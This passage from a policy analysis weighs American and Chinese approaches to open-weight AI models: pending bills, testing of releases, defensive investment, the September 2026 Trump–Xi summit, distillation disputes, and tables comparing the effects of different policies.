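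If Congress barred any open model above a fixed level of hacking ability, American companies might be unable to publish even models weaker than Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If the limit rose with the best open model, Z.ai and Moonshot would in effect set the American limit. A reasonable compromise is to quickly check a model that is clearly weaker than existing open models in every dangerous skill, and to require full testing, including fine-tuning attacks, for one that might exceed them. Biology would also need a fixed limit, because even a few more people with a working biological weapon could do enormous harm.

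Lawfare rejects the idea that the United States must go without rules at home because China will not adopt any. China already has a registration system that could block releases. A two-week American test would also reduce American influence far less than did the years when American companies chose to publish few strong models.

Most of the American bills are at an early stage. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

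| Measure | What it would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| No Adversarial AI Act | Keep Chinese models out of federal agencies | Introduced, June 2025 |
| CAISI bill | Put the testing centre into law | Advanced by the House Science Committee, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and transparency reports | Introduced July 2026; a supporter sought a committee vote in September |
| "Kill switch" bill | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Unveiled, July 2026 |
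| Bill on American open models | Promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Advanced in Congress by early September 2026 |
| Voluntary review before release | Give officials early access to advanced models | Operating without open weights; officials were considering including them in August 2026 |
| Rule on renting chips abroad | Limit Chinese access to advanced computing | Issued, 16 November 2026 |
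| Disclosure of Chinese models | Make companies reveal that they use them | Under consideration, November 2026 |

### Preparing for weights that nobody can recall

A government can also assume that strong open models will keep coming and try to limit the damage from their misuse. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls for society at large to prepare, alongside better technical safeguards and new standards. Truth on the Market recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

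Better defences work against attacks made with any model, whoever published it. In the earlier example of 103 attacks a year, withholding the new model prevents three, while defences that stop one attack in ten prevent about ten. Those defences also keep working when a Chinese company publishes a stronger model.

Much of what governments can do is routine. A financial regulator can make banks fix basic weaknesses and let them use AI tools to find other weaknesses. A government can pay maintainers of important open-source software, who struggled this year to repair flaws as quickly as Claude found them. It can also pay for vaccines and protective equipment, although these take far longer to produce than a software update.

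Governments should also test foreign models quickly. The House chairmen want systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and some analysts want the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release. Three days is enough to run automated hacking tests but probably too short for a serious biology study, so an early report should list what testers have not yet measured.

Strengthening defences raises the fewest legal problems and is open to countries with no leading AI companies. Kenya cannot limit the supply of Nvidia's chips or stop Moonshot from publishing model weights, but it can require its banks to fix security flaws in their systems. Defences will still fail sometimes, especially in small organisations, and they do little for victims of sexual deepfakes.

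### What the Trump–Xi summit produced

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced agreements to communicate about AI but no known limits on it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) summarises the White House's account. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term both leaders agreed to use for AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but have not said publicly what counts as one.

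Neither commitment restricts the publication of open weights. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

According to Stan, Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so a treaty that let an international body approve models seems very unlikely under this administration. A narrower agreement might be possible, in which each government promises to warn the other 30 days before one of its companies publishes weights above an agreed level of hacking or biological ability. Neither would have to stop a release, and both could warn their banks and hospitals. Beijing's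 registration system could supply the information, but Washington would need a way to get it from American developers, since its review excludes open weights.

Chinese officials have long accused the United States of stretching national security to hold back Chinese companies. Their complaint has some merit when it comes to open weights. American politicians treat China's free models as a plan to make others dependent, while the American government promotes its own open models partly to gain influence. The American government has published little of its evidence for some of its distillation claims. In June it also cut off two American models worldwide, whereas the Chinese government cannot cut off a copy of Qwen running on a server in Nairobi.

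China is using this difference to win support. Cheung and Wang compare China's new international AI organisation, WAICO, with the development bank it set up a decade ago. The bank offered finance, while WAICO mainly offers access to models, though countries already have much of that access because they can download the weights. IAPP adds that countries that adapt a model like Kimi K3 do free research and development for China. This benefits China, but it gives a country with few alternatives little reason to refuse the model.

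The Chinese criticism is weaker on other points. Using false accounts to extract a competitor's answers is not ordinary competition. Chinese companies also train political censorship into their models, and Beijing has drafted its own export controls. A third country can reasonably accept the free weights and still doubt that the releases will continue.

### Where the policies conflict

Strict conditions on American releases can help Chinese developers. If a review delays every American open model by six months, more businesses will build on Chinese models such as Qwen or Kimi, and attackers will use those models too. This is a good reason not to put weak models through a long review, but it does little to justify publishing a model that would give attackers an ability they cannot get from Chinese ones.

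Successful chip controls would make American open releases more dangerous. In the earlier example, lengthening the Chinese lag from four months to six doubled the harm added by the same American release. If Washington slows Chinese developers, it should therefore test American open models more carefully. It is now tightening chip controls while leaving open weights out of its review.

An American open model can also undermine efforts to prevent distillation, because nobody can limit how a Chinese company queries a model running on its own servers. The Manhattan Institute says fear of distillation is one reason the leading laboratories do not release the weights of even their older models.

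Restrictions on Chinese models may also make diplomacy harder. Washington would have trouble asking Beijing to hold back dangerous weights while sanctioning the companies that would have to cooperate. Officials could reduce the conflict by punishing specific cases of fraud and keeping the incident channel separate from trade disputes. A general ban would make the conflict much harder to reduce, and it would not remove Chinese models from the countries where they are most popular.

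The table compares the likely effects of each policy if a government carries it out reasonably well.

| Policy | Misuse | Diffusion | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on government purchases | Almost no effect | Reduces dependence in public services | Little effect if research is exempt |
| General ban on Chinese models | Little effect on criminals; defenders lose useful tools | Lowers China's share at home, but not abroad | Researchers lose models such as Qwen |
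| Chip and computing controls | Delay some dangerous abilities | Could reduce or encourage Chinese open releases | Strong Chinese models arrive later |
| Action against distillation | Some delay | May slow Chinese competitors slightly | Closed models may reveal less to outsiders |
| Support for American open models | Adds harm if they lead in a dangerous skill | Gives users everywhere another supplier | Large benefit if developers publish data and checkpoints |
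| Conditions on American releases | Most useful when the model would be the strongest available | Long reviews favour Chinese models | Delays access, but produces better test results |
| Stronger defences | Reduce harm from every model | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
| Agreement with Beijing | Large reduction if both comply | Third countries may lose the strongest free models | Fewer strong models to study, but possibly shared tests |
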